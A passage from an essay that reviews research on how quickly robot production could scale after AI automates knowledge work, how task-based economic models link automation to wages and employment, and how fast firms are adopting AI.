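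Maintenance costs are harder to predict. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quickly could robots scale up* pointed out that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, and estimated maintenance at closer to 220% of the purchase price. If owners paid that every year, a $30,000 robot working at human speed would cost about $10 an hour. That is still less than the American worker costs, but more than the worker paid $2 an hour.

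Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks. He assumes it does $30 of work an hour for all 168 hours of the week and leaves out running costs, so real owners would wait longer. In November 2026, the bank J.P. Morgan estimated that the cost of humanoids was only nearing that of human labour, according to The Standard's *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps* (2026).

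### How advanced AI could shorten the wait

All the estimates so far assume that people design the robots, run the factories and find the suppliers. If AI had already mastered knowledge work, it could do much of this and speed up robot production in three ways.

AI could first write better software for robots. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some remote jobs require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning from experience. People have used remote-controlled arms for skilled work since the 1940s, which suggests to him that poor control limits robots more than poor hardware does. If he is right, better software could quickly make many existing robots more useful, including some of the five million industrial robots in factories. But language models that are excellent at office tasks still struggle to grip a box, so skill with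 objects doesn't seem to come automatically with general ability.

AI could also direct human workers. Forethought imagines people wearing sensors, such as a phone's camera and microphone, so that an AI can watch their work and advise them in real time. It estimates that better instructions could double the output of individual workers, better management could triple the output of firms, and former office workers could double the number of people doing manual work. Together, these gains would multiply output about tenfold. The threefold gain is the least convincing, because it assumes that AI could bring an average firm up to the level of the best ones, which may also have better machines, locations or customers. But even a twofold gain would help to build factories sooner, without any new robots.

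The largest effect would come from robots that build more robots, along with the factories, machines and parts they require. Forethought calls the resulting growth an industrial explosion. To estimate its initial speed, Forethought starts with American manufacturers, whose annual output is worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment. At that rate, manufacturing could in principle reproduce its own capital in about two years. Forethought then assumes that AI management would make this two to four times faster, which gives a doubling time of a year or less. Elsewhere in the same note, Forethought says "a few years", and it describes the work as rough.

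Binder reaches a similar figure with more detailed data. He combines the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, with data on the equipment each industry uses. He then calculates how fast the economy could grow if machines replaced its workers and it reinvested everything it made. Output would double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows far more slowly because new factories can't run without people to staff them.

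With American production methods from 2017, an already automated economy could at most double each year, and Binder expects methods designed for robots to allow faster growth. Getting to such an economy would take longer. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot output rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. The robots needn't look human, and *Toward deep automation* argues that AI could transform production without large numbers of humanoids assembling other humanoids.

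The explosion isn't guaranteed to start, as *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) shows with a simple condition. Let *r* be the number of new robots that each robot adds per year without human help, and *L* its average life in years. The robots can replace themselves and multiply only if:

r × L > 1

With a three-year life, each robot would have to add more than a third of a robot per year. Without human workers, a fleet below that rate would shrink. Durability therefore matters much more for self-sustaining growth than in the table of production times. In the paper's full model, *r* can change as the fleet grows, so a large fleet might pass the threshold even if a small one couldn't.

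Forethought expects growth to accelerate because costs fall as factories gain experience. For the economy as a whole, past data suggest that output has to double about three times before costs halve. If the same applied to robots, the first three doublings might take a year each, the next three six months each and the three after that three months each. A fleet would then grow a thousandfold in a little over five years instead of ten. Forethought also suggests doubling times of days or weeks, based on how fast fruit flies multiply, but what biology can do is very little evidence of when engineers could match it.

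### What could slow it down

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon AI and robots could maintain and expand their own supply chain without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, gives a median estimate of 50 years and less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20.

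Lee's main concern is reliability. He expects going from a working prototype to at least 100 million cheap, easily repaired robots to take 10 to 20 years. A motor that fails after a week can make a robot worthless, and engineers often discover such faults only by running many machines for a long time. AI could analyse each failure faster and test some designs in simulation, but it can't make a year of wear happen in a day. Lee also doubts that written records contain everything workers know about running complicated machinery. Cotra replies that companies would have good reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

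Mining is about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so he argues that even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. But if a mine takes years to approve and open, the factories that depend on it have to wait, however cheap its ore is. Todd, in the discussion of his essay, passes on a suggestion that building a billion robots a year would require ten times the world's current lithium production.

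Powering the robots is less of a problem. At Todd's figure of 0.3 kilowatts each, 100 million robots working at once would use 30 gigawatts, about as much as 30 large nuclear reactors produce. Making the steel, batteries and factories would take much more energy. Binder estimates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

A few tasks might also still require people. Binder argues that even if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. This assumes that workers can move to wherever the remaining tasks are. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile that needs someone on site for the 1% of the work its robots can't do. He thinks similar tasks around the world would require a very large workforce.

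Political resistance might matter most in rich democracies, where robots would save employers the most money. Todd thinks a backlash could be large enough to get robots banned from many uses. Permits can also delay factories and power plants that nobody opposes in principle. The US government has already found that imported robots are a national security risk, which could lead to tariffs, and nearly all humanoids come from China. Binder argues that bans would fail because a country that allowed robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. That is a good reason to expect an industrial explosion somewhere, but it doesn't show when robots could take the jobs of American nurses or German bricklayers.

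### What this means for the gap

The delay between automating knowledge work and manual work has two parts: the time until capable robots exist and the time to build enough of them. Views differ on both.

| View | When a capable robot follows AI that can do knowledge work | Time to build enough robots |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 30% a year | Not specified | About 22 years for 100 million |
| Output doubles every year | Not specified | About 10 years for 100 million |
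| Output triples every year, as in a wartime effort | Not specified | About 7 years for 100 million |
| Lee | Probably much later | 10 to 20 years for 100 million or more |
| Binder | Soon, because the same AI can operate robots | A few years to reach tens of millions |
| LessWrong commenter, with AI far beyond human ability in charge | Soon | About one year to reach output of a billion a year |

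The commenter calls their estimate a guess, and it assumes governments waive most regulations. Binder's estimate is more plausible if AI can replace everyone who now runs industry, but it would be far too short if robots needed years of testing first. Lee's range fits the history of delivery robots and self-driving cars better, though neither industry had AI to do its engineering.

The time spent developing the software and the time spent building the robots can also overlap. If humanoid output doubled every year from 100,000 in 2026, makers would have built 6.3 million by the end of 2031. If software good enough for most manual work then arrived and could run on those robots, reaching 100 million would take four more years, instead of the ten it would take starting from 100,000 a year. But customers would have to keep buying twice as many robots each year while the robots still couldn't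 do most jobs, and demand from buyers such as laboratories and trade shows is limited.

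## Does automating most knowledge work lead to replacing most labour?

If robots take years longer to develop than software, AI could for a long time do almost all remote work but little physical work. Employers would not necessarily need far fewer people during that time, because when AI takes over some tasks, the work that still needs a person can become more valuable, and the people AI replaces can move to that work. Depending on how strong these effects are, most people could still have jobs after AI has taken over most of today's tasks, or wages could collapse even while some tasks still need people.

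### Production as a set of tasks

Economists usually study this question with a task model, which treats the economy's output as the result of many tasks, each done by people or machines. The effects of automation depend mainly on how well more of one task can make up for less of another.

In the version that Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use, machines can do a share Φ of all tasks, and only people can do the rest. As long as machines are plentiful enough for people to leave the automated tasks to them, output is:

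Y = A × [Φ^(1/σ) × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − Φ)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *Y* is output, *A* is general productivity, and *L* is the number of workers. *K* is the amount of machinery and computing power, measured by how many workers it could replace. The model assumes a constant elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the other.

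When σ is zero, tasks are needed in fixed proportions, like the frame and wheels of a bicycle. When σ is above 1, buyers switch so readily that they spend a larger share of their money on whatever gets cheaper.

### Fixed proportions

Suppose 100 people provide a service, with 60 doing tasks that AI can learn and 40 doing tasks it can't. AI then takes over the first group's tasks at no cost. If those 60 people join the other 40, 100 people are now doing what 40 did before, so output rises 2.5 times and everyone still has a job. In general:

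output after automation ÷ output before = 1 / (1 − automated share)

If AI does 90% of the work, output rises tenfold, and at 99% it rises a hundredfold. At 100%, output no longer depends on labour, only on machines, energy and materials. Automating the last 1% of the work therefore does more to make workers unnecessary than automating the first 60%.

In this example, if buyers want no more of the service than before, 40 people are enough and 60 lose their jobs. Everyone keeps a job only if buyers want 2.5 times as much and those 60 people can do the remaining work. A single firm may well see no increase in demand. Across the whole economy, though, customers who save money on one service can spend it on others, which creates work elsewhere if those services still need people.

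AI could therefore become able to do most tasks decades before it replaces most workers. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks in 2030 and the share it can't do halves every five years. By 2050 it can do 97%, and with fixed proportions everyone could still be employed. But that would require output to grow by about 15% a year, nearly four times the rate that Karger and colleagues' experts expect even if AI progress is rapid. If growth were slower and automation continued at the same speed, some people would be out of work.

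### When tasks can replace each other

The next table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to other values of σ. It assumes that machines could do the work of 100 times the human workforce, and that output before automation is 1.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output, 60% of tasks automated | Workers' share of income | Output, 90% of tasks automated | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
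| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2.5 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 98% | 55 | 55% |
| 1 | 31 | 40% | 87 | 10% |
| 2 | 70 | 8% | 96 | 3% |

With σ at 2, workers receive 8% of income even though people still do 40% of the tasks. Buyers have mostly switched to what machines make, so they hardly need the tasks that only people can do. With σ at 0.5 and the same level of automation, workers receive nearly all income because people are scarce relative to machines. The model assumes that everyone who wants a job finds one, so it covers effects on pay but not on unemployment.

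Estimates of σ don't settle which row is realistic. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites research that puts the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States between 0.45 and 0.87. With unlimited machines, automating 60% of tasks would raise output about fivefold at the lower value and more than a thousandfold at the higher one. The estimates also describe capital and labour as a whole, in an economy where machines couldn't yet do most mental work.

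Software and physical goods are probably poor substitutes for each other. A video call can replace some visits to a doctor, but legal advice cannot replace a roof, even if it is free. That suggests a low elasticity of substitution (σ) between remote and manual work, which favours manual workers.

### If AI could do all remote work and no manual work

Dingel and Neiman estimate that people could do 37% of American jobs, or about 59 million, entirely from home. If AI did all of those jobs and the rest of the economy had to expand in proportion, the outcome would depend on what those workers did next.

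If all the displaced workers moved into the other 63% of jobs, output would rise by a factor of 1 / 0.63, or about 1.6. The number of people in those jobs would have to grow by 59%, which would mean tens of millions of former office workers becoming carers, builders or drivers. If none of them moved, output would stay the same and 37% of workers would be unemployed. Epoch AI's model of automation and growth, *GATE* (2025), allows for both extremes. The actual outcome would be between the two, because many people could retrain but would need time, licences and equipment.

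AI would not directly replace most workers in either case. It could still harm people in manual jobs if office workers sought those jobs faster than demand for the work grew. But a builder with free design, accounting and scheduling could finish more houses and perhaps earn more.

GATE is less informative about this case than about automation in general, because it uses one constant number for how tasks depend on each other. It can't represent the possibility that two kinds of office work replace each other easily while office work and bricklaying don't. The GATE paper acknowledges that real patterns are likely to be more complex and to change over time.

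### Bottlenecks in the economy

A bottleneck task is one that AI can't do and that limits everything depending on it. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such tasks weak links. In the paper's model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, so every task is essential. If machines supplied infinite amounts of every task except one, total output would still equal the output of that one task.

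Jones and Tonetti used this model to study American growth since 1950. They found that machines improve at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs, so the main benefit of automating a task is that it starts to improve at the machines' rate. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. These figures are preliminary and rely on ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks businesses automated each year, a method the two economists call heroic.

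In their simulations, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. This is a sign that the model has broken down, but also that growth before then would be extremely fast. Incomes explode only once machines have taken over the last weak links. If manual work still needed people, the explosion couldn't happen in this model, however good AI became at remote work.

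Office work has weak links too. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. AI that could do all remote work would remove that weak link, leaving only the weak links that require a body or a human being.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the difference between economists' modest forecasts and AI companies' dramatic ones to disagreement about bottlenecks, or "weak links". But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as automation spreads through tasks quickly enough. If robots were only a few years behind software, manual work might not be a bottleneck for long enough to matter much.

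### Small estimates and their assumptions

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu produced one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect. Jones and Tonetti report that he expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* sets out two assumptions behind small estimates of this kind. The first is that firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks. The second is that savings on harder tasks will be smaller than those measured so far, which come mostly from tasks that are easy for AI. For example, if firms automate 5% of all work by value and save 15% of its cost, the total gain is 0.75%, or less than 0.1% a year over a decade.

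Neither assumption would hold if AI could do all remote work cheaply. The affected share would be 46% of American wages, on Dingel and Neiman's figures, and firms would save most of the cost of that work. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore a forecast that AI won't get that far within a decade, or that it won't be profitable if it does. It can't be used to predict what would happen to labour if AI did.

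### Bottlenecks within a job

The same reasoning applies to one person's work. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a product's quality as the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the whole product. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

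Suppose a worker divides 40 hours equally among four tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. Set the starting quality of each at 1. A machine that also works at quality 1 then takes over some of them:

| Tasks automated | Worker's hours per remaining task | Quality of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33 ≈ 2.4 |
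| 2 | 20 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 |
| 4 | None | 1 |

After three of the four tasks are automated, the worker can spend four times as long on the last one and, in this example, does it four times as well. A machine would have to match that higher standard to replace the worker without any loss of quality, so the last task is harder to automate than it looked at the start. The example overstates how hard workers are to replace, since spending four times as long on a task rarely makes the result four times as good, and an employer may accept lower quality to save a salary.

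Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when AI automates part of their job. Exposure scores measure the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Gans and Goldfarb argue that when those tasks depend on each other, the scores overstate how many people will lose work.

This protection disappears if AI can do every task in the job. A billing clerk whose work is all remote would have no tasks left to concentrate on. But Epoch AI labels all five of the most important tasks as remote in only about 13% of American occupations.

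### How wages can fall before the last task is automated

Korinek and Suh show that workers can be in trouble well before AI can do everything. As automation spreads, the available machines have to cover more tasks while people crowd into fewer. Workers earn more than the machines that could stand in for them only as long as:

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

If there are enough machines to do the work of ten times the workforce, labour stops being scarce when AI can do about 91% of tasks. Past that point, there are more people than the remaining tasks require, so some go back to work that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine instead.

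Wages can fall suddenly as AI becomes able to do more tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model, with ten times as much machine labour as human labour and σ at 0.2, wages rise to nearly seven times their original level by the time AI can do a little over 80% of tasks. They then drop by about 85%, back to roughly where they started, by the time it can do 91%. Only people could still do the remaining 9%, but that would no longer keep their pay high.

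More investment in machines raises wages again, as long as some tasks still need people. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, with four possible courses:

| Scenario | What AI can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks it can't do shrinks steadily but never reaches zero | They rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They collapse near full automation |
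| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | They collapse sooner |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks soon, perhaps most cognitive work, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then recover as investment catches up |

The burst of automation is the closest match to AI that can do all remote work but no manual work. The size of the collapse depends on how many machines there are. If remote work is 46% of all work, labour remains scarce only if there are enough machines to stand in for more than about 85% of the workforce. That number may be easy to reach if AI runs cheaply on existing chips. If chips are in short supply, many office workers could keep working alongside AI, but they would earn no more than the AI costs.

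Total pay, like the hourly wage, depends on which of two changes is faster. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income collapses only if the set of tasks that need people shrinks faster than the value of human work on those tasks grows. If the number of such tasks halves while the value of human work on each remaining one triples, total pay rises.

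### Which work is essential

Jones and Tonetti assume that every task is essential. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that many aren't. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and gives growing food, producing energy and maintaining infrastructure as possible examples. He calls the rest supplementary, which might include the arts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics. People value this work, but the economy can keep growing without more of it.

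His argument assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work, including physical work by controlling machines, and that computing power grows without limit. If only people did some bottleneck task, they would hold back everything else, so it would always be worth using more computing power on that task. Machines would therefore do all bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. People may keep some supplementary work because computing power is more useful elsewhere.

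Wages in this economy stop rising as the economy grows, but they don't fall to zero. If the computing power needed to replicate an hour of someone's work costs $20, no employer will pay that person more than $20 an hour. Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before AGI, but labour's share of total income tends towards zero as computing power grows.

Fortune (2026) presented this as an argument that most human work won't be automated, because it isn't important enough. Restrepo makes the weaker claim that much of today's work "may never be automated". People who keep such jobs have little bargaining power, because employers could replace them with AI if they became too expensive.

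If AI could do all remote work but no physical work, the first premise would be false. Farmers, electricians and repair crews would still do bottleneck work, and their pay could keep rising with the economy. Restrepo's conclusions apply only once robots can do those jobs.

His second premise may also take a long time to matter. He cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, while a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would then have 80,000 to eight million times the computing power of all computers. If the computers' power doubled every year, they would catch up in 16 to 23 years. AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same work, which would shorten the wait.

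### Why firms might automate only part of a task

AI can also do part of a task and leave the rest to people. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) studied when this is cheaper than full automation. They argue that accuracy becomes much more expensive as it approaches perfection, because each further reduction in errors takes far more data and computing power. A firm may do better to buy a fairly accurate system and pay people to handle the cases it can't.

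In simplified form, the yearly cost of a task is:

cost = W × (1 − δ × r) + κ

Here *W* is what the task costs when people do all of it, δ is the share of the task that AI could in principle do, *r* is the fraction of that share that the chosen system takes over, and κ is the cost of the system. Suppose people do a task for $100,000 and AI could do 80% of it. A system that takes over 70% of that 80% costs $20,000, and one that takes over the full 80% costs $70,000.

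| Who pays for the system | No AI | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | $100,000 | $64,000 | $90,000 |
| Ten firms, sharing the cost equally | $100,000 each | $46,000 each | $27,000 each |

Partial automation is cheapest for a firm that builds its own system. If ten firms share a system, full automation is cheapest because each pays little for the extra accuracy.

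Li and colleagues found the same pattern in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of data, model size and task difficulty to measure what accuracy costs. They also surveyed 3,778 people about how accurately workers do visual tasks, then estimated the cheapest choice for 420 such tasks across the American economy. The percentages below are shares of workers' pay for the visual part of their work.

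| Scale of deployment | Fully automated | Partly automated | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system | 2.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole economy shares one system per task | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

Li and colleagues emphasise that partial automation is often the cheapest choice in the long run, not just a step towards full automation. Their firm-level results support this, but their economy-wide results strongly contradict it. General-purpose language models are closer to the economy-wide case, because one company develops a model and sells it to everyone, which spreads the development cost. Each firm still has to pay to connect the model to its own files and check its work.

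The extent of automation also depends on the kind of task. Airport security screeners usually sort what they see into fewer than ten categories, and almost all the automation in their job is full rather than partial. Zoologists may have to distinguish more than 250 categories of animals or plants, and AI takes over only part of that work.

Full automation in this study means automating only the visual part of a task. Even for screeners, the most affected occupation, that part takes up 24% of working time. Across the economy, it accounts for less than 4% of all labour pay. The study also assumes that wages and tasks don't change, and its survey dates from 2023, so its figures are a better guide to how costs affect automation than to how much work AI could do now.

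### Work that people want a person to do

Some jobs may survive because customers want a human or the law requires one, even if AI could do the work equally well. Full automation of labor (FAOL) wouldn't end these jobs, because its definition excludes them.

Restrepo doubts that this preference is strong. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never gets tired and is always available, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. These are good examples of work that people judge by its results. The argument is weaker when the person is part of what the customer is buying. People still watch human chess players, although computers have beaten the best of them for decades, and sending a more capable substitute wouldn't improve a visit from a friend.

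Laws could also reserve some work for people, such as that of lawyers and judges. GATE leaves out such rules, though its developers suggest adding them. A society may want a person to pass sentence or take the blame when a bridge collapses. But one engineer could sign a hundred designs drawn up by AI, so requiring a signature may save very few jobs. Demand for human care and companionship protects more work, because the person's time is the service.

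Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", and their examples include priests and judges. In their model, enough of this work would keep labour scarce, and wages would keep growing even after full automation became technically possible. The amount needed depends on what people buy as they get richer. If they always spent a fifth of their income on services from other people, workers would always receive about a fifth of all income, however cheap everything else became. If they wanted only a fixed number of hours of such services, workers' share would shrink as the economy grew.

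Restrepo's limit on wages wouldn't apply to work that customers would never accept from a machine, since no amount of computing power could replace the worker. He rules this out by assuming that enough computing power can always make up for the lack of a human. If that assumption is wrong for even a modest share of spending, his prediction that labour's share of income falls to zero is wrong too.

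### A moving baseline

In all these models, people could also keep working by doing things that nobody does yet. Gans (2025), in *Is the Dividing Line between AI Automation and Labour Clear?*, assumes that robots can do any task. Even then, robots won't do every task if people can find new ones that are cheaper to give to people, because the robots would be more useful elsewhere.

New tasks also affect how we should read forecasts. Suppose people do 100 tasks today and AI takes over 90 of them by 2040, while people take up 40 new ones. AI would then do 90% of today's tasks but only 64% of the tasks that exist in 2040. A forecast that AI will do 90% of human work by 2040 could therefore be right about today's tasks but wrong about the tasks that exist then.

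Economists disagree about how new such tasks are. Jones and Tonetti treat most innovation as a new way to do an old task, such as tilling soil with a GPS-guided tractor instead of an ox. Korinek and Suh break jobs into much smaller pieces and argue that new jobs only recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for an AI was a new job a few years ago, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If AI already has those abilities, it can do the new job as soon as the job appears.

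How much work new tasks provide therefore depends on how long AI takes to learn them. If people create *n* new tasks a year and each stays out of AI's reach for an average of *T* years, the number that people are doing at any time settles at:

new human tasks = n × T

If four new tasks appear each year and each takes ten years to automate, people have 40 of them to do at any time, but only four if AI learns each one within a year. Past generations could train for a new occupation and expect to spend much of a career in it, because automating the work took decades.

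If AI could do all remote work, including kinds that don't exist yet, new office jobs would last only until someone tried using AI for them. Lasting new jobs would have to involve physical work robots couldn't do, or something customers wanted from another person.

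## How quickly does capability turn into use and job loss?

The bank JP Morgan estimates that AI assists with about 6% of working hours in the United States, although it could in theory affect nearly two thirds of tasks (cited in Rai, *AI adoption could put 24 million knowledge-worker jobs at risk*). Employers who want to use AI more have to connect it to their records, check its work and rearrange jobs around it. They may then hire fewer people or produce more with the same staff.

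### Why exposure estimates have no dates

The best-known estimate of exposure is *GPTs are GPTs* (2024). Eloundou and colleagues judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task in O*NET takes without lowering its quality. About 15% of tasks met this test with a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% did when they allowed for software that companies might build around the model. They didn't estimate when anyone would build that software or how long employers would take to adopt it. A task that takes half as long still needs a worker, so these percentages are not shares of work that AI could take over.

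*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, uses a different test, which is whether a technology has already been demonstrated. It estimates that such technologies could automate activities that take up about 57% of US working hours. The figure covers both physical and mental work, and includes machines that don't use AI. A technology that has been demonstrated can still be far from a reliable product, as laboratory robots show. The report says that adoption may take decades and that the 57% is not a forecast of job losses. McKinsey sells advice on reorganising companies around new technology, so it has an interest in a large figure.

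*Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory, compares what language models could do in each occupation with how people use Anthropic's model Claude at work. Fortune's *The white-collar jobs most exposed to AI, according to Anthropic’s own data* (2026) reports that AI could automate 94% of computing and mathematical tasks but handles only about 33%, though neither figure measures exactly what the article says.

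The 94% is based on ratings like those in *GPTs are GPTs*, so it includes tasks that AI would only speed up. The 33% measures what Massenkoff and McCrory call observed exposure. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the share of working time spent on tasks for which people use Claude significantly, with use that only assists a worker counting half. A score of 33% for programmers would mean that these tasks took up a third of their time if they delegated all of them to Claude, or two thirds if they used it only for assistance.

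Observed exposure can also overstate or understate use. It counts a task once AI use is significant, even if many people still do that task without AI. But it leaves out other companies' models and light use, and the data are from late 2025. The gap between 94% and 33% is therefore partly a gap between possible and actual use, and partly a result of how Massenkoff and McCrory measured each.

### How much firms use AI now

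Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau surveys showing that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025. Those firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms are more likely to use AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

Large companies are moving faster. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The Stanford economist Nick Bloom and his colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, and most reported little measurable impact so far, according to Upwork (2026).

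A firm counts as a user in the Census data whether it has automated a whole department or uses AI to draft a few letters. Korinek and colleagues therefore separate two things:

share of work done with AI = share that AI can reach × share of that work for which people use it

For mid-2026, they put the share of work within AI's reach at 14%, the average observed exposure across all occupations, and the use of AI within that share at 10%. Multiplying these gives 1.4% of all work. They chose 10% instead of the Census figure because firms that have adopted AI use it for few tasks, and not every time they do those tasks. JP Morgan's figure of 6% of hours is higher than 1.4%, perhaps because an hour can count as assisted when AI helps with only part of it.

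### What takes the time

Several things would delay an insurer that wants AI to settle claims for storm damage. It first has to connect the model to customer records and payment systems, some decades old. Once the model can send money, a fraudulent claimant might hide instructions to it in an uploaded document, so the insurer also has to limit what the model can do and monitor it. Staff have to check a sample of decisions, and lawyers have to settle who pays when the model wrongly rejects a claim. A regulator may require a person to decide disputed cases. Even with all this in place, customers won't get their money much sooner if they still have to wait two weeks for a surveyor to inspect the roof.

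Researchers who studied people's conversations with Claude estimated that it let people work about five times as fast. Field trials and data from leading firms suggest that workers get only about 35% to 57% more done on the tasks where they use AI, according to the range that Korinek and colleagues adopt. A conversation doesn't include all the time a worker spends finding the right files, checking the answer and persuading colleagues to accept it, and the gap between the two estimates is some evidence of that extra time.

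Reorganisation can take longest. The usual example is the electrification of American factories, which the economist Paul David made famous in 1990. Factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s but gained most from them in the 1920s, after owners had replaced the single central drive shaft with many small motors and changed the layout of their buildings.

AI might spread faster than electricity did because it can do some of the work needed to adopt it. An agent that can write software can help connect itself to an old database, and one that uses a computer the way a person does may not need a special connection. Millions of people also started using chatbots without waiting for their employers to provide them. But better AI does less to speed up court cases or public consultations on new rules, and a firm may want to see a full year of results before it lets an agent approve large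 payments.

### Software as the leading case

Programming avoids many of these obstacles. Programmers can test much of their work automatically, they rarely need a licence, and they can adapt the tools themselves. Even so, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

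A simple calculation shows how the first two figures could fit together. If writing code takes up a share *f* of the work behind a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before, then:

releases after ÷ releases before = 1 / (1 − f + f / 2.8)

The result is 1.3 when *f* is about 36%. The rest of the work would include deciding what to build, testing it, fixing problems and reviewing colleagues' changes. If those steps got no faster, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%.

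Code review is a likely limit because the work grows with the amount of code. When a team proposes 2.8 times as many changes, its senior programmers have to read 2.8 times as many or approve them with less care. A second AI can do some of this checking but may miss the same mistakes as the first.

The calculation is only one possible explanation. The 180% figure is the largest effect on activity, and programmers may have used AI for small changes that weren't worth a release. The lack of extra downloads suggests that demand is another limit. A company that can't sell more software might cut staff even though AI can't do a programmer's whole job.

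### What has happened to young workers

The strongest evidence that AI is already affecting employment concerns early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers remained stable. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, puts the gap at 19%.

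The 16% decline is relative to employment in less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 16% of these workers lost their jobs. If employment in less exposed occupations grew from 100 to 110, a fall from 100 to about 92 in exposed ones would produce the same figure. The adjustment was mostly in the number of jobs and hardly at all in pay. It was largest in occupations where people use AI to automate work instead of to assist with it, which is what one would expect if AI were the cause.

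The comparison also controls for shocks that affect a whole firm. If a company loses a big customer and stops hiring in every department, this doesn't count as an effect of AI. But the controls wouldn't remove the effect of a company cutting only its junior office jobs for some other reason, which it might do if it had hired too many people during the pandemic.

Remote work could also explain the decline. People can do many of the most exposed jobs from home, and firms whose experienced staff work remotely may avoid hiring beginners because they are hard to train remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a decline when they left out occupations that people can do remotely, and also when they left out technology firms, so remote work can't be the whole explanation. But leaving out those occupations removes much of the exposed work, including most programming, so the check can't measure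 how much of the decline among young programmers is due to AI.

Massenkoff and McCrory looked at the same age group in survey data and found a 14% relative decline in the rate at which people started jobs in exposed occupations. The result is barely statistically significant. The decline might reflect young people staying in their existing jobs or choosing another career, and surveys sometimes record job changes that didn't happen. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations, TechInformed reports.

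Some sources appear to agree because one repeats another's finding. For example, Anthropic (2026) says in its economic policy framework that entry-level workers in exposed occupations have seen weaker employment growth, but its source for this is Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study.

### Why total unemployment has hardly changed

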